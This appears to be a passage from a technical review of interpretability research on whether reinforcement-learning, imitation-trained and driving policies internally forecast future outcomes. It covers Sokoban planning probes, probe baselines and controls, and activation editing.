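The assembly line is an easy case because the right decision depends only on the current part. In other tasks, such as the puzzle Sokoban, the best action now depends on what the agent will do many steps later. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

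In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a reward-trained Sokoban agent that has no built-in simulator of the game. The agent's network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers, each with a memory grid that matches the board and holds 32 numbers per square. The network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before every move.

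They labelled each square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". A linear probe predicted each label from the 32 activations at that square alone, which takes only 160 weights for the five classes. These probes did far better than the same kind of probe fitted to the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares as input helped the raw-board probes a lot but the activation probes hardly at all, so the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

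The decoded labels, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues show selected examples in which routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Sometimes a route runs into an obstacle and a longer one replaces it. The researchers also measured the probes' accuracy across 1,000 episodes in which they held the agent still for the first five steps, giving the network 15 extra ticks. Accuracy improved over those ticks. The board did not change, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

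Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the agent follows them. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To edit the plan at a square, they added the probe's weight vector for the desired label to the activations there. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction label at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels they edited the agent's own planned path, and in the other they edited a box's planned path.

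| Edited layer | Agent's path | Same, random vectors | Box's path | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were similar in size to the real ones. Their success rates varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors also sent the agent the long way round. The comparison is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

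Bush and colleagues saved the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Versions with more accurate decoded plans also solved more additional levels when given the five extra steps of thinking time.

### A plan need not contain a value

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same architecture, also trained on reward, and tested it on much harder levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The decoded plan is worse than usual when such a circle begins, and improves faster during the circle than at comparable moments elsewhere. Giving the network six extra thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.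 Training apparently favoured this behaviour because it gives the network time to finish the plan before a push that can't be undone.

Their edits had a weaker effect than those of Bush and colleagues. Editing the box plan changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were cases where the requested push would have got a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%, although three attempts give more chances to succeed. Edits to the agent's own path worked in only 7.1% of cases, compared with more than 90% in the handcrafted levels.

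Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole route in levels where an alternative was readily available, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box or agent currently stood, so the rest of the plan still followed the original route. The low figure for the agent's path may also mean that the network chooses the box moves first and derives the agent's moves from them, but neither study establishes this.

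A search algorithm in the usual sense generates several plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe for value but could not find a representation of the value of each plan. For anyone hoping to read expected reward, this matters more than what they did find. The amount of thinking time that helped on a level also did not correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not choose between plans by comparing their values. Bush and colleagues interpret the replacement of blocked routes as evaluation of plans, but a network could replace a blocked route by a learned rule of thumb, without scoring either route.

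This network was trained to estimate the value of the current position, using a critic that shares layers with the actor. One hidden layer of 256 units feeds both the actor's output and the critic's. The critic's output is a linear function of that layer, so the critic is already a linear value probe on a layer that the actor uses. Fitting another probe to predict value from that layer would mostly recover what the critic already computes.

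A value probe on earlier layers could also succeed by calculating the return itself from the agent's planned path. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of the game, each step gives a reward of −0.1, each box placed on a target gives 1 and finishing the level gives 10. A level solved in 30 steps with no box moved off its target therefore has a total reward of 4 + 10 − 3 = 11, and one solved in 40 steps has a total of 10. Among levels that the agent solves, the return from the start depends mostly on the length of the solution. A linear probe with access to the whole board could add up the signals for "the agent will step here" and get a fair estimate of the return by counting squares. Those signals would be a real forecast of behaviour, but the probe would be converting them into reward. A count would miss repeat visits to the same square, and it couldn't distinguish a long solution from a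 long failure, so testing the probe on levels that the agent fails would help to show whether it was only counting.

### Longer horizons and other agents

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studies agents that see only their surroundings, whereas a Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step. In the paper's environment, ForageWorld, an agent must find food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid, and every death puts it in a new arena. The policy is a recurrent network trained with PPO. Early in an episode, the agent makes loops out from its starting point and back, and later it travels more directly between food patches it has already visited. The researchers could decode the agent's future position from the network's memory with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

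Training included one extra objective that required the network to track its position relative to the starting point. The network's memory therefore contains the agent's current position by design, which already limits where the agent can be 50 steps later. The agent's habit of commuting between known patches narrows the possibilities further. The decoder might predict the future position by combining these facts, even if the network holds no planned route. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone hardly distinguishes planning from step-by-step decisions based on memory. Their evidence for planning comes from decoding, so it is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, where editing the plan redirected the agent.

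How much a network's internals add to a forecast depends on the kind of agent. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger compared four reward-trained agents in Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model of the game. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans. IMPALA, a simpler actor-critic agent, neither plans explicitly nor behaves as if it does. For each agent, they trained a predictor on the current state and action, then added the agent's internal computations to the inputs. The predictor forecast either the agent's next five actions or whether the agent would step on a certain blue tile within five steps. The second target has the same form as a hazard label.

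The internals improved predictions of the next five actions a great deal for the explicit planners, moderately for the DRC and very little for IMPALA. They improved predictions about the blue tile only for the explicit planners. Chung and colleagues suggest that the other agents probably ignore the tile because it has no bearing on their task. If so, a driving policy whose reward includes a collision penalty is more likely to forecast collisions than, say, passing a blue car. The activations may also contain no more information than the scene itself about a hazard missing from the reward.

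They also tried forecasting without the agent's internals, by running the agent in a learned world model and recording what it did. For the DRC and IMPALA this worked very well, even better than using the internals of the explicit planners. The advantage depended on a good world model. When they made the model smaller, the environment random or the state only partly visible, forecasts from internals generally lost less accuracy. Traffic is random and partly hidden, which favours using internals, but the experiment used a box-pushing game and forecast five steps ahead.

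These studies suggest that a reward-trained policy is more likely to forecast an event when the event affects the reward and when the current choice depends on later ones, as it does in Sokoban because of the irreversible pushes. Extra computation before each move also seems to help. In a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that was good in the short term but worse at long range. But recurrence isn't necessary, since both Sokoban teams also report evidence of plans in a network without it.

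### Pong, where the probe found the ball

Dumas and colleagues looked for a representation of value in an actor without using value labels. They trained PPO agents to play two-player Pong against each other and mostly studied one with separate actor and critic networks. Their method adapts Contrast Consistent Search, which finds a direction in the activations by requiring scores along it to satisfy a logical constraint. Pong is zero-sum, so a position's value for one player should be the negative of its value for the other. They fed the network the same moment from both players' points of view and trained a linear probe to give the two views opposite scores. A second term in the loss kept the probe from scoring both views 0.

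This procedure recovered value in the critic's last layer, but in the actor it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features satisfy the constraint perfectly, because a ball on one player's side is on the far side for the other. They were much more prominent in the activations than anything resembling value. Changing the weight of the second loss term didn't help much.

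Probes trained with labels did appear to find a representation of value in the actor. But the labels were the critic's outputs, and this critic gave roughly even values until the ball had already passed a player. A probe could match such labels largely by detecting a missed ball, which is a fact about the present. Dumas and colleagues report no numerical scores and describe the work as an initial exploration, so it can't establish that the actor doesn't represent value. It does illustrate a mistake that is easy to make with driving policies, where the apparent size of the vehicle ahead could be taken for a danger signal.

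### A forecast from copying actions

So far, all the evidence for forecasts in reward-trained policies comes from games and grid worlds with a few discrete moves. For robots with continuous motion, the clearest result on how training shapes a forecast comes from a policy trained without rewards.

Yang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPolicy*, started from a common type of imitation-trained policy, which outputs a short sequence of actions called a chunk. Its loss depends only on the current chunk, so training does little to make the network represent anything beyond it. Along with the actions, their baseline network outputs an updated version of the vectors that describe the current situation. As a result of this training, the update was almost a copy of its input, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (identical directions score 1).

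AdaPolicy gives that update something to do. During training, a second action head must predict the next chunk of the demonstration, and its only information about the situation is the updated state from the first. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{current}} + \beta\, L_{\text{next}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second chunk. Gradient descent doesn't adjust the second head, which is a slowly changing average of the first. The error on the next chunk can therefore shrink only if the updated state carries more information about what comes next. Engineers discard the second head after training, so the deployed policy costs no more to run.

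The researchers then froze the policies and fitted linear probes to predict where the manipulated object would be at several future moments. They removed stretches in which the object stood still, because a probe could succeed there by predicting the object's current position. On a block-stacking task from the simulation benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, the average error was 15.76 pixels for the baseline and 9.45 for AdaPolicy. At the longest horizon, 48 steps, the errors were 17.62 and 9.44 pixels. On ten tasks from MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, the improvement was much smaller, from 2.67 pixels to 2.48. This improvement came from the longer horizons. At four steps, AdaPolicy was slightly worse than the baseline.

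Doubling the baseline's chunk length lowered the RoboTwin error only to 14.06 pixels. Training the updated state to match image features from the actual future gave an error of 14.07 pixels. For this task at least, predicting later actions through a bottleneck produced a more decodable forecast than predicting the future scene.

The new objective also raised the policy's average success rate, from 67.8% to 81.2% over 50 MetaWorld tasks and from 77.0% to 86.3% over six tasks on a real robot arm. When Yang and colleagues kept the extra loss but blocked its gradient from reaching the updated state, MetaWorld success was 67.7%, no better than the baseline, so the gain depended on the loss changing the policy's own layers. This does not show that the policy uses the decoded positions, because the same gradient could have improved other features.

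In a further test, the updated state responded to proposed actions. The researchers fed candidate action chunks into the frozen network and ranked them by how close the updated state came to the state for a goal image. Choosing actions this way brought the object within 5 centimetres of the goal in 29.5% of trials, compared with 17.8% using the baseline's states. A state that changes appropriately with the proposed action is closer to what is needed to forecast hazards than one that reflects only the demonstrator's usual next move, because the danger of a truck ahead depends on whether the car brakes.

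The probes predicted object positions, not failures or rewards, and the block-stacking result rests on 20 test episodes of a single task. The lower error shows that the training objective made future positions easier to decode from the policy. But the comparison doesn't include a probe on the frozen image features that all these policies receive, so some of the information about future positions may already have been available in the image.

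## Telling the policy's forecast from a correlate of the environment

A camera image of the road contains a lot of information about the next few seconds. If a probe on a driving policy's activations predicts collisions well, it may be reading a forecast the policy computed, or it may be computing its own from image information preserved in the activations. The probe can score equally well in both cases, so researchers compare its score with those of other probes that have no access to anything the policy computed, or that are tested where cues in the scene no longer help predict collisions.

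### What a network can and cannot add

Let $O$ be everything the policy has observed so far, $Z$ its activations and $Y$ a later outcome, such as a collision within two seconds. The network computes $Z$ from $O$, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(O;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. A policy's activations hold no more information about the outcome than its observations do, however good the policy is. A policy that uses random numbers to choose its actions is a partial exception, because activations computed after the numbers are drawn also reflect those numbers, which affect what happens next.

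Processing can still make information easier to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. Decrypting it adds nothing in the sense of the inequality, but a person or a program can then predict the text's label far more easily. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes:

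$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach with $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without $X$. The difference, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$, can rise from one layer to the next. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) likewise argues that the language model BERT's representations contain the same information as the original sentence but are much more useful to other models.

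Suppose a road has two lanes. The number $x_1$ is +1 if the car is in the left lane and −1 if it is in the right, $x_2$ gives the truck's lane in the same way, and a collision follows whenever the lanes match. If all four combinations are equally common, the best logistic probe on $x_1$ and $x_2$ outputs 0.5 every time. Now suppose one unit in the policy computes the product $x_1 x_2$. A probe on that unit is always right, even though the unit adds no information beyond $x_1$ and $x_2$. The unit encodes whether the car and the truck currently share a lane, and the probe learned to predict collisions from this because it was fitted to labels from the future.

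A low score is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss information that is present in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

### Replacing the policy's activations

The raw-input baseline is the same probe fitted to the policy's observations. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the policy's processing has made the forecast no easier to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) turns the comparison into a measurement of what the activations add to the baseline:

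$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y \mid O) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid O) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid O, Z)$$

Researchers fit one probe to the observations and another to the observations and activations together, then compare their losses. In a deterministic network, the activations $Z$ are a function of the observations $O$, so the ordinary mutual information $I(Z;Y \mid O)$ is zero. Any improvement from adding the activations therefore means that they make information already in the observations easier for the probe to use.

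How much a linear probe on the raw input rules out depends on the input. The probe is a strong baseline on a Sokoban board, where each square already has a symbol, but a very weak one on camera images, because little about trucks can be inferred from the brightness of a given pixel. Beating it on images shows only that the policy extracts visual features, which was already clear. A non-linear model trained on the same frames and labels is a fairer baseline for images. It should receive as many past frames as the policy does, since closing speed can't be determined from a single frame.

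The same problem arises with text. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a language model that must decide when to speak up in a conversation, and warns that clues in the text can make a probe on the model look better than it is.

A baseline can also be too strong. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) compared its probes with probes on simple chemical counts. One target, a molecule's flexibility, was defined as its number of rotatable bonds divided by ten. The paper removed that count from the baseline, which could otherwise have predicted flexibility exactly. Similarly, if hazard labels come from the time to collision, a baseline that receives the time to collision already has the quantity that determines the labels.

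A random projection multiplies the input by a matrix $R$ of random numbers. Similar inputs stay similar, so a probe on the projection can still predict success when a new frame resembles frames that came before a success. If a probe on the policy's activations scores no higher, this resemblance is enough to explain its score. The projection can't make anything linearly decodable that wasn't already, since $w^{\top}(Rx) = (R^{\top}w)^{\top}x$ is itself a linear probe on $x$.

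An untrained network with the policy's architecture but random weights also includes the non-linear layers and the way the network pools its inputs. Whatever a probe can decode from it doesn't depend on the policy's training.

The study by A S and colleagues shows why this control matters. Their policy, SynFlowNet, builds molecules step by step and was trained with a standard drug-likeness score as the reward. They fitted linear probes to its activations for eleven chemical properties, including drug-likeness. Probes on an untrained network of the same architecture did essentially as well on all eleven, and on drug-likeness they came within 0.005 of those on the trained policy. The policy's own reward could therefore be decoded even though training had contributed almost nothing to the result. Drug-likeness is a property of the current molecule, which makes it easier to decode than a future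 collision, but a probe for expected reward that lacks this control is open to the same objection.

The remaining replacement is an encoder from outside the policy, usually a network trained on general images. Such an encoder can recognise objects and their positions, but it was not trained to choose actions. A probe on its features shows how well rewards and hazards can be predicted from vision alone. For a VLA, it would also help to probe the pretrained model from before the robot training, since any improvement over that model must come from learning to act.

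### Shuffled labels

A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels unrelated to its input. To check for this, researchers can shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it on held-out data, where it should do no better than chance. If it does better, information has leaked between the training and test sets.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of language models, uses a more demanding version. It gives each input a random label and keeps that label when the input is reworded, so a probe can succeed by memorising inputs. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. In driving, each junction would get a random hazard label that stays the same for every drive through it, and a probe that predicts these labels well is recognising junctions.

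Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels can't rule out that it reads a real correlate of the outcome, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any such correlate. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether rollouts of OpenVLA, an imitation-trained policy, succeed. On one group of tasks its balanced accuracy was 0.976, compared with 0.498 for shuffled labels and 0.550 for a probe that received only the identity of the task. But the probe's input was the average of the activations over the whole rollout, including the end, so it could have succeeded by recognising that the object had arrived.

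### Same task, same moment

Some tasks fail more often than others, so a probe can predict failure from the task alone, without any information about how the current attempt is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language-model agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other only once. Consider a predictor that gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9, and uses nothing else about the attempt. There are 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful attempt. The predictor correctly orders the 81 pairs that match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and gets the one pair that matches a failure on the easy task with a success on the hard one wrong. The other 18 pairs come from within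 a task and are ties, which count half. The ROC-AUC is therefore 0.90 over both tasks, although it is 0.5 within each task.

In general, the pooled score is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same agent. In the example $w$ is 0.18. In the large collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, it was below 0.0007, so the pooled score contained almost nothing about individual runs. On one collection, a predictor that used only failure rates scored 0.945 pooled and 0.500 within tasks. Probes on the hidden states of two language models, fitted early in the run, averaged 0.509 and 0.513 within tasks. The same hidden states encoded which code repository the agent was working on almost perfectly.

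The low numbers may not carry over to robots, because these were software agents and the signal from observable behaviour grew stronger later in the runs. But the same arithmetic applies to robots. If a few junctions in a driving benchmark account for most of the crashes, a probe that only recognises those junctions will have a high ROC-AUC for predicting crashes.

Comparing within tasks doesn't always weaken a result. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they still helped separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

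For robots, elapsed time is another shortcut. A robot that is still working long after most attempts have finished is probably failing, so a probe can predict failure from elapsed time alone. Matched pairs remove both shortcuts. The researcher takes two moments from the same task and time step, one with a higher label than the other, and counts how often the probe gives the higher-labeled moment the higher score. Because both moments share the same task and elapsed time, a probe that relies only on these does no better than guessing, which gives 50%.

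If the probe works on held-out tasks, that rules out a different kind of cue, one that predicts success only in the tasks the probe was fitted on. The position of a particular drawer handle might be such a cue. A probe that fails on held-out tasks is harder to interpret, because the policy may have no general forecast or may encode its forecasts differently from task to task.

### Success in frozen robot policies

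Zhang and colleagues applied most of these controls in their study of imitation-trained robot policies, published in May 2026. They used 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed rollouts of LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Their target was the discounted success label described earlier, which is 0 throughout a failed rollout. For each source of features, they report the best layer:

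| Features given to the probe | R², familiar tasks | R², new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 (policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (outside image encoder) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (outside image encoder) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 (policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own joint state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the episode elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
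| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A clock or a task label (bottom two rows) explains almost none of the score, but the random projection explains a lot of it. DINOv2, trained on images alone, and CLIP, trained on images with text, come within 0.07 of π0.5 without any training in robot control. Neither can encode an expectation about whether π0.5 will succeed, so their probes must be decoding something visible in the scene, such as how far the plate is from where it should go.

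Only the remaining gap of about 0.05 between π0.5 and DINOv2 could be particular to the policy, and even that has more ordinary explanations. π0.5 was trained on robot images, so it may represent robot scenes better, and choosing among several of its layers gives it more chances of a good score. Its best score came from its vision encoder, which doesn't process the instruction. π0, a policy from the same family, did far worse than either outside encoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0's representation has discarded information about the scene in favour of information about actions.

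The same signal appears in networks that have no policy, so the result doesn't depend on one model. This breadth strengthens the claim that frozen networks contain information about success. But it is also evidence against a special role for the policy, which weakens the case that the policy forecasts its own success.

The results on matched pairs look more impressive. Ten probes on π0.5's vision-language layers averaged about 92% accuracy, and none fell below 89%. The paired frames shared a task and a time step, and their labels differed by at least 0.20. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a frame from as early as 160 steps before the end of a successful rollout can be paired with one from a failed rollout. Frames from two successful rollouts can also be paired if one rollout is about to finish and the other needs at least 23 more steps. Matching therefore controls for the time step but not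 for differences in the scene, and in many pairs the plate may be almost in place in one frame and still far away in the other. The obvious check is to give the same pairs to probes on DINOv2 and CLIP, but the reported results cover only π0.5.

Zhang and colleagues' shuffled control is weaker evidence than it seems. They kept the fitted probe and randomly swapped which frame in each pair counted as the higher one. Any probe would score about 50% on this test, whatever it had learned, so their 49.67% mainly confirms that the scoring works.

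Results on other benchmarks limit the claim further, because the probes there learned what success looks like in particular tasks. The R² for OpenVLA on CALVIN-D fell from 0.30 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new ones, and the R² for the π0.5 vision encoder on RobotWin fell from 0.87 to −0.85.

The researchers also changed the instruction while keeping the image the same. If the probe decoded an expectation of success at the stated goal, its score should usually fall when the instruction names a goal the robot isn't pursuing. The original instruction scored higher in 53.7% of pairs in one run and in fewer than half in two others. It usually scored higher for the wine rack and lower for the drawers. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this kind of test strong decodability, and the probe doesn't pass it. A forecast of success wouldn't always favor the original goal, since another goal may be just as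 achievable early in an attempt, but it should favor it more often than the probe did.

### Choosing actions with the probe

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to help choose π0.5's actions. For each of the 16 candidates, the selection program ran the five-action simulator trial described earlier and scored the resulting observation with the probe. The researchers compared this method with picking a candidate at random and with taking the policy's default output.

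| Task | Default | Random candidate | Selected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The improvement over random choice was statistically significant for the plate (p = 0.003) and the wine rack (p = 0.026), but not for the three tasks together (p = 0.061). Achieving it took about twice the computing time of random choice and more than twenty times that of the default.

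The program made these choices using both the probe and results from the simulator. If any candidates completed the task during their five simulated actions, the program discarded the rest and used the probe only to choose among the successful ones. Otherwise, it put the probe's score and the simulator's reward on the same scale and added them. The program therefore used actual outcomes from the near future, which no policy has on a real robot. Near the end of a task, picking whichever candidate succeeded would also improve the success rate, even without the probe.

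The probe may well have contributed to the gain. If the simulator gives reward only for success, every failed candidate gets the same reward, and the probe then decides between them. But the reported comparison doesn't include a selector that uses success and reward without the probe, or one that uses a probe on DINOv2, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is due to π0.5's activations. The experiment also doesn't show that π0.5 uses the information the probe reads, since a separate program chose between the candidates.

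### When expectation and outcome part

All these controls share a weakness. In ordinary data, a competent policy's expectation, the true outcome and the visible cues mostly agree, so a probe that follows any one of them will seem to follow the others. Cases where they disagree are much more informative because they can show which one the probe follows.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) built such a test for language models in *Masked by Consensus*. They asked whether a model's own activations, recorded just after it reads a question, are better than another model's at predicting whether the first model will answer correctly. On the full test sets, the model's own activations had little or no advantage. But the two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could predict one model's success by predicting the other's.

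The researchers therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, but still trained them on all the training questions. A probe trained only on the disagreements could have predicted whether the other model would succeed and reversed the answer. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics they still had no advantage. The probes' overall accuracy was also much lower on the disagreements, so most of what the original probes had picked up was how hard a question is for any model.

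The same design would work for driving. One could start two policies, A and B, from the same saved simulator state, thousands of times, and record whether each one crashes. Two probes would then predict A's crashes, one from A's activations and the other from B's activations on the same observations. The test would use only the starts where exactly one policy crashes.

Driving adds a complication that the question-answering test avoids. A's last layers encode the action A is about to take. If A brakes and B doesn't, a probe can detect the braking in A's activations and infer that A won't crash. This would give A's own activations an advantage even if A had forecast nothing. The remedy is to give both probes A's next action as an additional input and check whether the advantage remains.

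Accidents caused by a policy's misjudgement are a more direct test. Suppose a policy fails to react to trucks in low sun and drives into them. If a probe decodes the policy's expectation, its hazard score should be low just before these crashes, because the policy was expecting a clear road. A high score means that the probe is using information the policy didn't act on. That probe would be better for warning of crashes but worse for measuring what the policy expected. The test requires independent evidence of the policy's expectation, and driving on is only weak evidence, since a policy might do so for other reasons.

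The comparison is easier for agents that contain a world model, a component that explicitly predicts the agent's next internal state from its current state and action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, checked such predictions directly. In one experiment on CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, they gave a planner the true state but added noise to its predictions. Probes still decoded the state perfectly at every noise level, but the reward fell as the predictions got worse.

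Trained systems show a similar gap between what probes can decode and what the agent predicts. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which both learn partly from reward, could solve simple tasks even though their world models predicted poorly. When the models learned from images, their predicted CartPole motion diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Yet probes decoded positions with low error in most conditions. In these environments the current state and future actions fully determine what happens next, so an outside observer could have used the decoded state to make a better forecast than the agent's own. Velocities were harder to decode, which explains part of the agents' difficulty.

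### Same roads, different rewards

Researchers can also vary what a policy expects by changing its training reward. Suppose two policies learn on the same roads, but only one loses reward for coming close to other vehicles. Training then gives them different reasons to predict a close pass, even in the same scene. A probe that only detects nearby trucks should work equally well on both policies, while a forecast created by training should differ between them.

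*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. It compares three driving policies that have the same architecture but were trained with different rewards, using reinforcement learning on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The study measured attention, not what a probe can decode. At each step, the policy's first layer assigns attention weights, which sum to 1, to 280 inputs describing the car, the eight nearest road users, the road, the traffic lights and the planned route. An attention weight shows how strongly the layer draws on an input but not what the network computes from it.

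| Reward | What it contains | Attention to planned route | Attention to other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights | 7.1% | not compared |
| Minimal | Basic, plus reward for progress and a penalty for leaving the route | 33.5% | 4.2% |
| Complete | Minimal, plus terms for comfort, speeding and short time to collision | 16.4% | 5.6% |

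The policy with no reward for following a route attended little to the route. The complete policy, which loses reward whenever the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, attended more to other road users than the minimal policy did. During calm phases, its attention to them was also higher in 16 of 26 suitable scenarios, by 151% on average. In the other ten, it was the same or lower.

The study also found that the measured strength of such a relationship depends on how the data are combined. The researchers computed a risk score from the time to collision and tested whether the complete policy's attention to other road users rose with it. The rank correlation was 0.088 when they pooled all time steps from 50 drives, and 0.291 when they computed it within each drive and averaged the results.

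Pooling can make a real relationship look weak or even reversed. For example, in a quiet suburb, risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and attention from 8% to 10%. In a busy city street, risk rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and attention from 3% to 5%. Attention rises with risk in both drives, but the rank correlation over all four points is −0.6 because attention is lower overall on the busier street. With the programming agents, pooling had the opposite effect and made a useless predictor look excellent. Computing the correlation within each episode avoids both errors because it removes the effect of anything that stays constant during a drive.

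Correlations bunch up near 1 and −1, so Benabdelouahad and colleagues converted each drive's correlation $\rho_i$ to $z_i = \operatorname{arctanh}(\rho_i)$, averaged the $z_i$ and converted the result back with $\tanh$. They also checked whether attention rose merely because risky moments have more vehicles nearby. Controlling for the number of vehicles lowered the correlation only from 0.262 to 0.247.

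The 3.3-fold gap reflects both the change of method and a difference in the drives included. The within-drive average leaves out 19 drives in which risk hardly varied, while the pooled figure includes them. A fairer comparison would use the same 31 drives for both.

The evidence that the reward affected attention has larger gaps. The attention results come from one trained network per reward, so some of them could be due to differences between training runs. The basic policy drove only three scenarios and crashed in two. The complete reward adds three terms at once, so the effect of the time-to-collision penalty can't be separated from that of the comfort and speeding terms. The policies also drive differently, so after the first moments of a scenario they no longer face the same scene. The researchers acknowledge this for the calm-traffic result, but it applies equally to their most striking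 finding, that in five scenarios attention rose with risk under one reward and fell under the other.

A version with probes could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would train several networks per reward, changing one reward component at a time, and feed all of them the same recorded observations. Because the inputs and hazard labels are the same, a difference in probe scores that is consistent across training runs must come from what the networks learned. An event that affects none of the rewards, such as passing a blue car, would serve as a check, because its score should stay the same across the networks.

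Even a clear difference might not mean that the policy forecasts collisions. Penalizing short times to collision could lead a policy to represent gaps and closing speeds more prominently. A linear probe could then combine these present quantities into a hazard score, much as the probe in the two-lane example used the product of the lanes. Adding the gap and the closing speed to the baseline would show whether the activations contain any further information about the future.

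## Changing the forecast to see whether the action changes

A probe can beat every baseline and still read information that the policy never uses. To test whether the policy uses it, researchers edit the activations while the network runs and observe what the vehicle or robot does.

### Adding and removing a direction

Both basic edits use the weights of a linear probe, whose score is $w^{\top}z + b$. The first edit adds a multiple of the weight vector to the activations:

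$$z' = z + \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This raises the score by exactly $\Delta$, and no smaller edit does so. The second removes the component of the activations that lies along $w$:

$$z' = z - \frac{w^{\top} z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Afterwards the score is $b$ for every input, so the probe can no longer tell one moment from another.

Suppose the hazard probe in the truck example gives a weight of 3 to the activation for the closing gap and 4 to the activation for the car's own speed, with no offset. Activations of (2, 1) then score 10. Adding (0.6, 0.8) raises the score by 5. Removing the component along the weights leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

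If the researcher rescaled the activations before fitting the probe, they must first divide each weight by the spread of its activation. In a VLA, they must also choose which tokens to edit, because many probes read an average over all of them. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) add the same vector to every token and prove that this is the smallest change that shifts the average by a given amount. Their program edits only when the score leaves a chosen range, and only enough to bring it back to the edge.

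### What to expect if the policy uses the forecast

Raising the hazard score on an empty road should make the car do what it does when a real hazard of that size is ahead. It should slow down rather than swerve, brake harder after a larger edit, and start slowing about as early as it would for a real truck. If a driving policy computes explicit paths for surrounding traffic, researchers can edit those paths instead and look for the same effects.

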